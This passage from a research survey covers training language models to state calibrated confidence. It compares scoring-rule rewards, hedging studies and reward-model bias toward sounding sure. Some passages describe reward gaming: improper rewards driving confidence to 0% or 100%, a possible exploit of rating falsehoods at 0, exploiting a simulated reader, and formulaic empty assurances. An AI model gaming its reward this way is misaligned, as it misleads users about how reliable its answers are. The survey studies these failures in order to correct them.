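Kapoor and colleagues expected that calibration would eventually have to become part of a model's main training, and warned that the correctness labels would then keep changing as the model learned. Reinforcement learning handles this because it grades new answers from the current model at every step. Damani and colleagues suggest that having to keep up with a changing model may make the learned confidence generalize better, but this is only one of three possible explanations they offer for their results. In 2022, Lin and colleagues had already called reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule the more principled approach, but they chose supervised fine-tuning, partly because it was easier to do through OpenAI's interface.

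## Training hedged prose that readers can rely on, 2020 to 2026

Most of the methods so far produce a number, which a scoring rule can grade directly. But chatbot users mostly read prose, which conveys confidence through hedges such as "probably" or "I think", through tone and through the amount of detail. Without special training, models hedge poorly. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, and that the degree of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

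A proper scoring rule requires a probability, and "probably" doesn't have a fixed one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on how confident a model seemed in each of 80 hedged answers. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi, and some readers of the same answer gave ranges that did not overlap.

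Training a model to hedge accurately requires a way to interpret its prose. Researchers have used a classifier trained on human labels, a language model that stands in for the reader, and a table that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities. In each case, the model being trained learns to be calibrated to that interpretation, and other readers may understand its words differently.

### A correctness predictor that sets the tone

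Mielke, Szlam and colleagues described the earliest of these systems in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (2020). They worked with BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. It got only 4.8% of trivia questions right, but it answered about 29% of the questions in a confident tone.

Mielke and colleagues built a system with two parts. The first is a predictor that uses the chatbot's internal representations of the question and the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The second is a version of the chatbot that rewrites the answer to sound more or less sure. They trained this version by adding a control token to each prompt to mark one of three tones: admitting ignorance, expressing doubt, or sounding confident. A classifier trained on 2,000 human-labelled replies supplied the tokens for the training data.

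At first, changing the marker often changed the answer too. When the researchers set it to a confident tone, only 57% of correct answers stayed correct. They then trained the model to take its original reply as input, along with a second marker for keeping the content the same, and the figure rose to 88%.

The finished system uses a confident tone when the predicted chance that an answer is right is above 0.375. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

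Most of this improvement came from the new system sounding confident far less often. Of 3,793 test answers, the original chatbot gave 1,062 confidently and the new system gave 72. The new system gave roughly 190 right answers in total but only about 28 of them confidently, so it expressed doubt about most of what it got right. Asking for a doubtful tone every time was enough to raise the share of confident answers that were right to 22.2%, because the few answers that still came out confident were right more often. The predictor's ECE of 0.018 is also less impressive than it looks, because accuracy was near 5% and predicting 5% for every answer would give an ECE close to zero.

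The human labels show that tone is hard to judge. Three annotators agreed on whether an answer was right in 94% of cases, but all three agreed on how confident it sounded in only 44%.

### Rewarding the reader's forecast

A paragraph contains many claims, and its hedges may apply to only some of them. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) give a model's text to a reader, ask the reader a related question, and grade the reader's forecast of the answer rather than the text itself. A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if its text leads that reader to calibrated forecasts.

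Training has two stages. The first, summary distillation, teaches the model to express confidence in its writing. The model writes several paragraphs in response to the same request, and a commercial language model merges them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs give one answer and 5% another, the summary might give the first a 90% chance. This again uses consistency-based confidence, but applies it to claims throughout a paragraph. Band and colleagues then fine-tune the model to write such a summary directly.

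The second stage is reinforcement learning with PPO. Let q be the request, z the paragraph the model writes, x the question, y its correct answer, and f(x, z) the reader's forecast, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is the log score of the forecast:

R = ln f(x, z)_y.

A text receives a reward of −0.29 if it leads the reader to put 75% on the correct answer, −2.3 if it leads them to put only 10% on it, and minus infinity if it leads them to rule it out. An unsure model therefore does better by naming the alternatives and saying how likely each is. One of the trained model's paragraphs gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance of being the right book and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%. The reward favours accuracy as well as honesty, because a calibrated forecast scores higher on average the more probability it can put on the right answer.

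Using people or a large model as the reader in every training step would be too expensive. Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate a large one's forecasts. One lists the possible answers mentioned in the paragraph, and the other assigns each a probability. Because it rates the answers separately, the probabilities need not add up to 1, and a paragraph that made three rival answers each look 90% likely would score well whichever was right. The full objective therefore has two more terms:

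ln f(x, z)_y − λ |1 − Σ f(x, z)_y′| − β ln [π(z | q) / π₀(z | q)].

The sum runs over all the listed answers y′. Multiplying calibrated probabilities by a factor s > 1 adds ln s and subtracts λ(s − 1). Because ln s < s − 1, the net change is negative when λ > 1. The last term penalizes the model π for drifting from π₀, the model after summary distillation, which limits how far π can exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

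The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and mainly compared it with the same base model trained by reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone. People read the paragraphs for the test in the table's second row, and a language model read them for the other question-answering tests. For the biographies, a language model checked each claim and judged how much confidence the text expressed in it.

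| Test | Trained for accuracy: accuracy | ECE | After summary distillation: accuracy | ECE | After both stages: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 63.3% | 0.367 | 61.0% | 0.166 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 57.4% | 0.163 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| Quiz-show clues (Jeopardy) | 64.1% | 0.359 | 62.5% | 0.162 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 56.1% | 0.439 | 54.9% | 0.313 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
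| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.5% | 0.389 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
| Biographies, per claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 44.5% | 0.301 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

Calibration improved on every test without a loss of accuracy. Accuracy on biographies rose, but Band and colleagues attribute part of the gain to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

The comparison model is a weak baseline for calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate in every row, so readers must have treated nearly all its answers as certain. The model after summary distillation is a stronger baseline, and reinforcement learning still cut ECE on trivia from 0.166 to 0.108.

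The out-of-domain results suggest that the model did not become much less confident when the questions got harder. If all of its remaining calibration error is overconfidence, the average forecast equals accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE). That gives average forecasts of 76% on trivia, 75% on quiz-show clues, 78% on science exams and 73% on biomedicine, although accuracy fell from about 65% on the first two to 39% on the last.

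### Training on whether a listener believes the answer

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) reduces the reader's job to accepting or rejecting an answer. A speaker model answers a trivia question and expresses its confidence in its own way. A program replaces the answer in the text with a placeholder, and a listener model gives a probability of accepting it. The listener could otherwise use its own training to judge the answer, but with the answer hidden it has to rely mainly on the speaker's wording.

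They collected ten responses to each of 10,000 questions from Mistral 7B, and counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability exceeded the median, 0.66. They then ranked the possible outcomes:

- Best are a right answer that the listener accepts and a wrong one that it rejects, which count equally.
- A right answer that the listener rejects is worse.
- A wrong answer that the listener accepts is the worst.

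Two responses to the same question with different ranks form a preference pair. About 14,000 such pairs went into direct preference optimization.

This ranking is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the best outcomes are worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a rejected right answer is worth m. If an answer is right with probability p, sounding sure scores p on average and sounding unsure scores (1 − p) + pm. Sounding sure scores higher when p > 1/(2 − m), or above about 67% if m is 0.5. The ranking favours sounding sure above that threshold and unsure below it, but it gives no reason to make 70% confidence sound different from 95%.

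The table compares models before and after this training, with the same simulated listener. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepted.

| Speaker | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.15 → 0.12 | 56% → 69% | 76% → 55% | 1% → 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 → 0.72 | 0.19 → 0.12 | 55% → 70% | 40% → 37% | 13% → 35% |
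| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.27 → 0.14 | 58% → 84% | 30% → 40% | 13% → 33% |

The models learned to say "I don't know" even though every response in the training data contained an answer. The untrained model did much worse on the questions that the trained model declined, so the trained model declined the right ones more often than not. Models trained from the chat versions of Llama 3, which were already instruction-tuned, declined only 5% to 8% of questions.

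Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested Mistral 7B's answers on people. Five annotators were shown answers to 100 trivia questions, as if from a teammate in a game, and accepted or rejected each one. Excluding questions the annotators knew the answer to left 79 responses from the original model and 78 from the trained one. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one. They accepted about as many right answers from each (31 and 30), whereas the simulated listener had accepted a much smaller share of right answers after training.

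The reduction in false acceptances is statistically significant, but the study is small. Part of the reduction may come from the trained model declining to answer, which leaves no answer to accept.

The training partly carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The share of responses rated truthful rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for a model trained only to prefer right answers. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%.

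### A score for every sentence

The reward based on forecasts grades a whole paragraph by one question, so it says little about which sentence deserved a hedge. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, reward confidence sentence by sentence. Their model writes a number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a fact-checking model compares the sentence with evidence such as a Wikipedia page. With both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let cᵢ be the confidence in sentence i, fᵢ its factuality score and n the number of sentences. The reward is

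r = (λ/n) Σ [1 + (fᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)) / R_max],

where λ and R_max are scaling constants. For each sentence this is the log score, which is best at cᵢ = fᵢ.

Zhang and colleagues chose numbers over hedges because software can read numbers and filter by them, and because adding them leaves the text unchanged. Numbers also remove the need to interpret the prose. Each sentence has a rating next to it, but may still sound as confident as it would without one.

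They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write in this format. They then trained it further with either more supervised fine-tuning, GRPO using the reward above, or direct preference optimization on pairs with the same sentences but different numbers. Training used WildHallu, a set of topics from real chatbot conversations. In the results below, the models rated the sentences of a fixed text. The ECE is adapted for graded factuality, and the rank correlation measures whether more factual sentences got higher confidence.

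| Method | WildHallu: ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: ECE | Rank correlation | PopQA: ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 | 0.237 | 0.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 | 0.259 | 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.062 | 0.63 |
| Preference pairs | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 | 0.017 | 0.63 |

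Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to rank sentences but not to get the level of confidence right. The other two methods taught it to do both, including on the two sets of topics left out of training. The untrained model had a low ECE of 0.060 on WildHallu, but its confidence numbers had almost no relation to which sentences were true.

The models' token probabilities help explain the difference. For one true sentence, the most likely ratings, in order, were 10, 0, 1 and 4 after supervised fine-tuning, and 10, 9, 8 and 7 after GRPO. This fits the argument by Li and colleagues that cross-entropy gives a number close to the target no more credit than a distant one. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on the absolute and the squared difference, but the log score worked better than either.

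Under this reward, a false sentence rated 0 gets the same reward as a true one rated 10, so a model could score well by writing obvious falsehoods and rating them 0. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informative, well-formatted text, and found that the trained models' responses were about as long and as factual as before.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) raises a different objection to GRPO with a Brier reward. GRPO compares whole responses, which can make different claims. One response might state five well-known facts with full confidence, and another five obscure claims with a justified 50%. Both are calibrated, but the first scores better, so training reinforces its choice of topic more than its calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* therefore uses preference pairs that make the same claims and differ only in confidence. The results above give this approach mixed support. Preference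 pairs did better than GRPO on PopQA but worse on WildHallu and biographies by ECE, and both methods carried over to new topics.

### Matching hedges to the model's internal uncertainty

From 2025, the goal in another line of work has been to make a model's hedges reflect its internal uncertainty, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy. This is called faithful calibration. Internal uncertainty is usually measured by how consistent the model's answers are over repeated samples, and training for faithful calibration does not require knowing the right answers.

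Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and computed, for each answer, the share of the others that did not contradict it. They converted this share to a hedging phrase using a table based on studies of how people understand such phrases, where 40% to 55% is "possible", 55% to 70% is "likely", and above 90% is "certain". Another model then worked the phrase into the answer, and they used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model to write the hedged version directly.

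The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between the confidence an answer expresses and the answer's consistency, averaged over levels of consistency. A score of 1 is perfect, and hedging unrelated to consistency scores about 0.5. For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the kind of question used in training, and to 0.76 and 0.77 on two other question sets. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

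The strongest results come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their model first learns through GRPO to write a numerical confidence for each sentence. The reward combines faithfulness, correctness, calibration against the facts, and format. A second model then rewrites the text, replacing the numbers with hedges that suit the audience. Separating the steps allows the style to change without new training and avoids reinforcement learning's tendency to settle on a few stock phrases.

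What is new is an extra signal, which they call metacognitive feedback. The model also predicts what share of its sentences have faithful confidence. If it predicts F′ and the true share is F, its self-assessment gets the score

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)².

When a response is more faithful than the average for its group, Liu and colleagues multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. This factor is 1.96 if the model predicts 80% and the true share is 60%, but 1.36 if it predicts 100% and the true share is 20%. Among faithful responses, training therefore favours those for which the model's prediction was more accurate.

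They trained on 2,000 questions from one dataset and tested on ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a refined version of the one above. The Brier score compares the model's internal confidence, not its hedges, with whether its answers are right.

| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuned with Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
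| Reinforcement learning without the extra signal | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| With the extra signal | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| With the extra signal, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned with Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra signal | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| With the extra signal | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |
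| With the extra signal, rewritten as hedges | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for faithfulness and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, both with prompts designed to improve it. The extra signal made the most difference for Qwen, where ordinary reinforcement learning did not help. On Llama, the extra signal raised faithfulness but worsened the Brier score.

A faithful hedge can still mislead, because a model with a misconception can be consistently wrong. Faithfulness can also produce strange answers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model that Eikema and colleagues trained replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley, a name the model itself had come up with.

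### When real readers differ from the simulated one

The two human studies above are encouraging. Band and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.116 with people and 0.108 with the simulated reader, and people accepted fewer wrong answers, as LACIE's listener had predicted. However, Band and colleagues told their readers to set aside what they already knew, and their model often wrote percentages. Readers agree much more easily on what "a 70% likelihood" means than on what "possibly" means. Of the eight sample texts they print from the question-answering tests, five attach percentages to the answer in question and three present it without real doubt.

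When confidence is stated only in words, language models and people can interpret it very differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 probability words and compared the results with pooled studies of people. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher probabilities. For "possible", the models averaged about 51% and people about 37%. A writing model trained with such a model as its reader would use "possible" for claims with about a 51% chance of being true, and people would underestimate that chance by about 14 points.

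A simulated reader's judgment of confidence may also depend on more than the hedge. According to Petridis and colleagues, earlier research found that models read the same phrase as more confident when they believe the statement it accompanies, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. LACIE reduces this problem by replacing the answer with a placeholder. People have biases too. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) notes that their readings depend on what they think of the speaker and on how serious the event is.

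Matching the average human reader would not solve the problem, because people also differ from one another. Suppose answers with a certain hedge are right with probability p, and readers take the hedge to mean various probabilities with mean m and variance v. If the readings do not depend on whether the answer is right, their expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v.

Training can shrink the middle term by teaching the model to use the hedge for answers that are right about as often as the average reader expects. It can shrink v only by teaching the model to use numbers or phrases whose meaning people agree on. "Possible" is a poor choice because some people take it to mean close to 0% and others close to 50%. If half of the readers take it as 5% and half as 50%, and the answers are right half the time, the expected Brier score is 0.35. If all readers ignored the hedge and assumed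 50%, the score would be 0.25.

How people read expressions of confidence also varies by language. Terranova and colleagues found that Italian and Hindi speakers read the least confident expressions as more confident than speakers of the other languages did, and that Japanese speakers read the most confident ones as less confident. Readings may vary more than they measured, because they excluded annotators who took a highly confident phrase to mean less than 40% or a very doubtful one to mean more than 60%.

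One response is to represent each hedge by a distribution of readings instead of a single number, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) recommends. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this without training the model that writes the answer. It searches a lexicon for hedges that fit a target confidence, then has a model rewrite the answer with them. But the distributions in the lexicon come from a group of language models, so they may share the upward bias that Petridis and colleagues found.

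Recent work on faithful hedging leaves this problem open. Eikema and colleagues use the same table of phrases to write the hedges and to grade them, so a high score shows that the model learned the table. People preferred Liu and colleagues' hedged texts to those from the earlier method about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit, but the ratings did not measure what probability people took from the hedges.

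### Blanket hedging

A model could reduce overconfidence by hedging everything, but whether training rewards this depends on the objective. Under both the log score and the Brier score, a model does worse by giving every answer the same average confidence than by accurately separating likely answers from doubtful ones. LACIE's ranking favors doubt because it treats rejecting a right answer as a smaller mistake than accepting a wrong one. Mielke and colleagues set their threshold using the share of confident answers that are right, a measure that does not penalize doubt about right answers at all.

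The models mostly learned the behavior their training rewarded. After training, BlenderBot sounded confident in 2% of its answers. Mistral 7B declined to answer a quarter of the questions after LACIE's training, but the people in the study still accepted 30 of its 37 right answers. The model trained on readers' forecasts expressed a wide range of confidence, which tracked accuracy across that range.

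But its prose became formulaic. Band and colleagues print ten randomly chosen texts from that model. Nearly all include a statement that the model doesn't know the details, and nine end with an expression of confidence in something very general. For example, a paragraph about metalloids gives a 70% chance that this is the right name for elements between metals and nonmetals, then ends with a statement of certainty that a name for them exists. The reward depends only on the answer to one question, so an empty assurance at the end doesn't lower it.

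## The first reinforcement-learning rewards for stated confidence, 2024 to early 2025

Fine-tuning a model on examples of stated confidence requires a target for each answer, such as "70%". Researchers can't observe the true probability that a particular answer is right, so most estimated it from accuracy on groups of questions or from repeated samples, and the estimates went out of date when the model changed. From 2024, several groups tried reinforcement learning instead. The model answers a question and states its confidence, a checker marks the answer right or wrong, and the reward depends on both the confidence and the mark. This method needs no target confidence, and the marks are always for the current model's answers.

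Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rewarding Doubt* that a model fine-tuned on constructed targets can only be as well calibrated as those targets. This is a fair criticism of targets based on agreement among samples, but not of Kapoor and colleagues' calibration tuning, which uses right-or-wrong grades directly.

### SaySelf: written reasons, then a Brier reward

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) still began with supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 100 answers from Mistral 7B to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions and grouped similar answers together. The target confidence for a right answer was its group's share of the 100 samples, rounded to a number out of 10. They dropped questions for which no sampled answer was right, so that the model would not learn to write wrong answers, but low confidence matters most on those questions.

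GPT-4 then compared one answer from each group and wrote, in the first person, why the model was unsure. One example in the prompt uses the question of which actor is married to the actress who starred in *Sky High*. In the sampled answers, 6% correctly pick Kelly Preston as the actress and 33% pick Kristen Bell. The suggested explanation is that the model is unsure which actress appeared in the film but favors Bell. Mistral learned to write its answer, then a reason like this one, then its confidence.

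The second stage used PPO with the reward

R = 1 − 2(a − q)²,

where a is the outcome and q the stated confidence. This is the Brier score, reversed and stretched to run from −1 to 1, so honesty is still the best policy. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.58 on average at 70% confidence and 0.455 at 95%.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues tried a simpler reward of q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. Its expected value is q(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is right. A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating 100% confidence whenever p is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. The results on HotpotQA were as follows.

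| Training | AUROC | Mean gap between confidence and outcome | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.667 | 15.6% |
| Supervised stage only | 0.65 | 0.370 | 37.1% |
| Both stages | 0.72 | 0.356 | 35.9% |
| Both stages, with the simpler reward | 0.51 | 0.613 | 37.2% |
| Both stages, without written reasons | 0.49 | 0.375 | 36.5% |

Xu and colleagues call the mean gap "ECE", but they average |q − a| over individual answers without sorting them into bins. The mean gap is not a proper score, and it is not very informative here. A model with 35.9% accuracy that always stated 0% would have a mean gap of 0.359, almost the same as the fully trained model's 0.356.

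AUROC is better evidence. Reinforcement learning raised it from 0.65 to 0.72, and raised it on all five datasets not used in training. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about one point.

With the simpler reward, the mean gap was close to 0.63, the gap for a model that always states 100%. Training apparently pushed the model's stated confidence to 100% and left it there, even though always stating 0% would have earned more reward because most of its answers were wrong.

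AUROC fell to chance without the written reasons, but this may have more to do with the training setup than with the importance of the reasons. Xu and colleagues' versions of two earlier fine-tuning methods also scored about 0.5, and other groups have trained informative confidence without written reasons.

### Rewarding Doubt: training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues dropped the supervised stage. In each training step, the model answers a question. The answer then becomes part of the prompt, and the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Only the confidence tokens receive a reward.

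Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe this as a betting game in which higher confidence is a larger bet. The reward is the log score, which is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, where q is the stated confidence. Because a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 would earn minus infinity, they clip the confidence, treating 0 as 0.001 and 1 as 0.999.

To see why honesty is optimal, take an answer that is right with probability p. Ignoring the clipping, the expected reward is

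E[R] = p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q),

which is zero only at q = p. The second derivative, −p/q² − (1 − p)/(1 − q)², is always negative, so this point is the maximum.

At a confidence of 9 out of 10, a right answer earns ln 0.9 = −0.105 and a wrong one ln 0.1 = −2.303. Bani-Harouni and colleagues rescale the rewards to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, these two rewards become +0.97 and +0.33. The last column of the table below gives the average reward for an answer with a 90% chance of being right.

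| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 out of 10 | +0.80 | +0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 out of 10 | +0.97 | +0.33 | 0.91 |
| 10 out of 10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

When an answer has a 90% chance of being right, stating 10 earns the same average reward as stating 5, although 5 is four times as far from the true chance. The log score penalizes wrong answers stated with certainty so heavily that 10 becomes the best choice only when the chance of being right exceeds about 98%. With a Brier reward, that threshold would be 95%. A model that maximizes its log-score reward on this scale is therefore only approximately calibrated, because it states 9 for any chance between about 85% and 98%.

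They trained five models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table compares each model before and after training. It also includes a probe, a small network trained on the model's internal activations and right-or-wrong grades.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Probe: ECE | Probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63.1% → 63.1% | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 66.6% → 65.0% | 0.02 | 0.85 |
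| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 41.9% → 41.9% | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 52.4% → 52.8% | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 66.9% → 68.3% | 0.03 | 0.87 |

Before this training, Llama 3 mostly stated a confidence of 8 or above. Training spread its confidence over a much wider range and made it far more informative. Accuracy hardly changed, even though the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence. Llama 3 was also trained on QAMPARI, whose questions have several right answers, to state a confidence for each answer. ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.69.

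The two Qwen models learned to rank their answers very well but still had an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15.

The probe had a lower ECE on all five models, which weakens the case against supervised learning, but it also had a lower AUROC on four of them. The comparison is loose because the probe scored answers to a different prompt, and those answers were correct less often (25% against 42% for Qwen2.5 3B). The reward has the practical advantage that the model writes its confidence itself.

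That advantage does not require reinforcement learning either, since Li and colleagues' supervised training also produces written confidence. Their training took minutes, while each run of *Rewarding Doubt* took seven days on one GPU, although much of that difference comes from the amount of training data.

### Why human feedback makes models sound sure

Chatbots usually go through another kind of reinforcement learning, based on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The chatbot then trains to earn high scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores depend on the stated confidence, regardless of the response's quality.

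Researchers took about 3,000 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and made two copies of each response. One copy ended with a random confidence from 0 to 3 and the other with one from 7 to 10. The open reward model ArmoRM gave the high-confidence copy the higher score for 97% of the chosen responses, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of the rejected ones. When the rejected response had high confidence and the chosen one had low confidence, ArmoRM scored the rejected response higher 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither stated a confidence.

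These experiments used numbers, but hedged wording has a similar effect. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave another open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. Plain openings such as "The answer is" had an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedges.

In the human comparisons used to train this reward model, they found hedges in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so people seem to dislike hedging more than they like explicit certainty. The difference in hedging is small, and hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. But a reward model that penalizes hedges favours plain statements, and in a separate experiment people relied on plain statements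 nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones.

The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that then led the updated RewardBench. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

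### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which requires knowing the right answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model before PPO begins. Write R(c, high) for the score of a chosen response with high confidence, R(r, low) for that of a rejected response with low confidence, and so on. With σ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability, the loss is

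L = −ln σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − ln σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high)).

The first term trains the reward model to score a chosen response higher when it states high confidence, and the second trains it to score a rejected response higher when it states low confidence. Both responses in a pair may be right, so where the datasets included ratings, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. After retraining, the reward model for Llama 3 8B gave the high-confidence version the higher score for 38% of rejected responses, down from 94%.

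The second correction, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model but removes the stated confidence before scoring the response. If the resulting score is r, the recent average score is m, and the stated confidence is s, the reward is

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

Suppose the average is 2. A response that scores 3 earns 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 10%. A response that scores 1 earns 0.2 at 90% and 1.8 at 10%.

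PPO-C's reward is not a proper scoring rule. Like the simpler reward in *SaySelf*, it changes linearly with the stated confidence s, so the best choice is always 0% or 100%. In PPO-C, the best choice is 100% if the response is expected to score above average and 0% if it is expected to score below, even though a below-average response can still be correct. PPO-M has a related weakness, since it teaches the reward model when confidence should be high or low, but not when it should be an intermediate value such as 70%.

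The table gives results when the models reasoned before answering. The tests cover grade-school maths (GSM8K), common sense (CommonsenseQA) and popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Model and test | Ordinary PPO: ECE | AUROC | PPO-M: ECE | AUROC | PPO-C: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
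| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.61 |

ECE fell in every row of the table, and accuracy never dropped by more than three points in the tests. On Llama 3, AUROC stayed low throughout and fell in four of the six comparisons with ordinary PPO, although Leng and colleagues report that it was consistently higher.

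On GSM8K, Llama 3 got 74% right after ordinary PPO, 77% after PPO-M and 76% after PPO-C. If all the calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was nearly 100%, 96% and 92% respectively. PPO-M and PPO-C made the model a little less confident overall but didn't teach it much about which answers were wrong.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested PPO-M and PPO-C on TriviaQA and found expected calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as the untrained model's 0.35. Neither method had been trained on trivia, unlike their own.

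The PPO-M loss worked better when added to direct preference optimization. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.19 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary preference training on the same extra data only reduced ECE to 0.35 and raised AUROC to 0.60.

Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's bias against hedging without retraining the model. They averaged its internal activations over hedged answers, did the same for direct versions of those answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the component along this direction from the activations before the model computed its final score. After this change, the model favoured hedged answers when it would otherwise have picked the wrong answer, and direct answers when it would otherwise have picked the right one. Its accuracy on the updated RewardBench stayed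 at about 70%. They did not train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so the effect on stated confidence is unknown.

### Answering ability as a secondary goal

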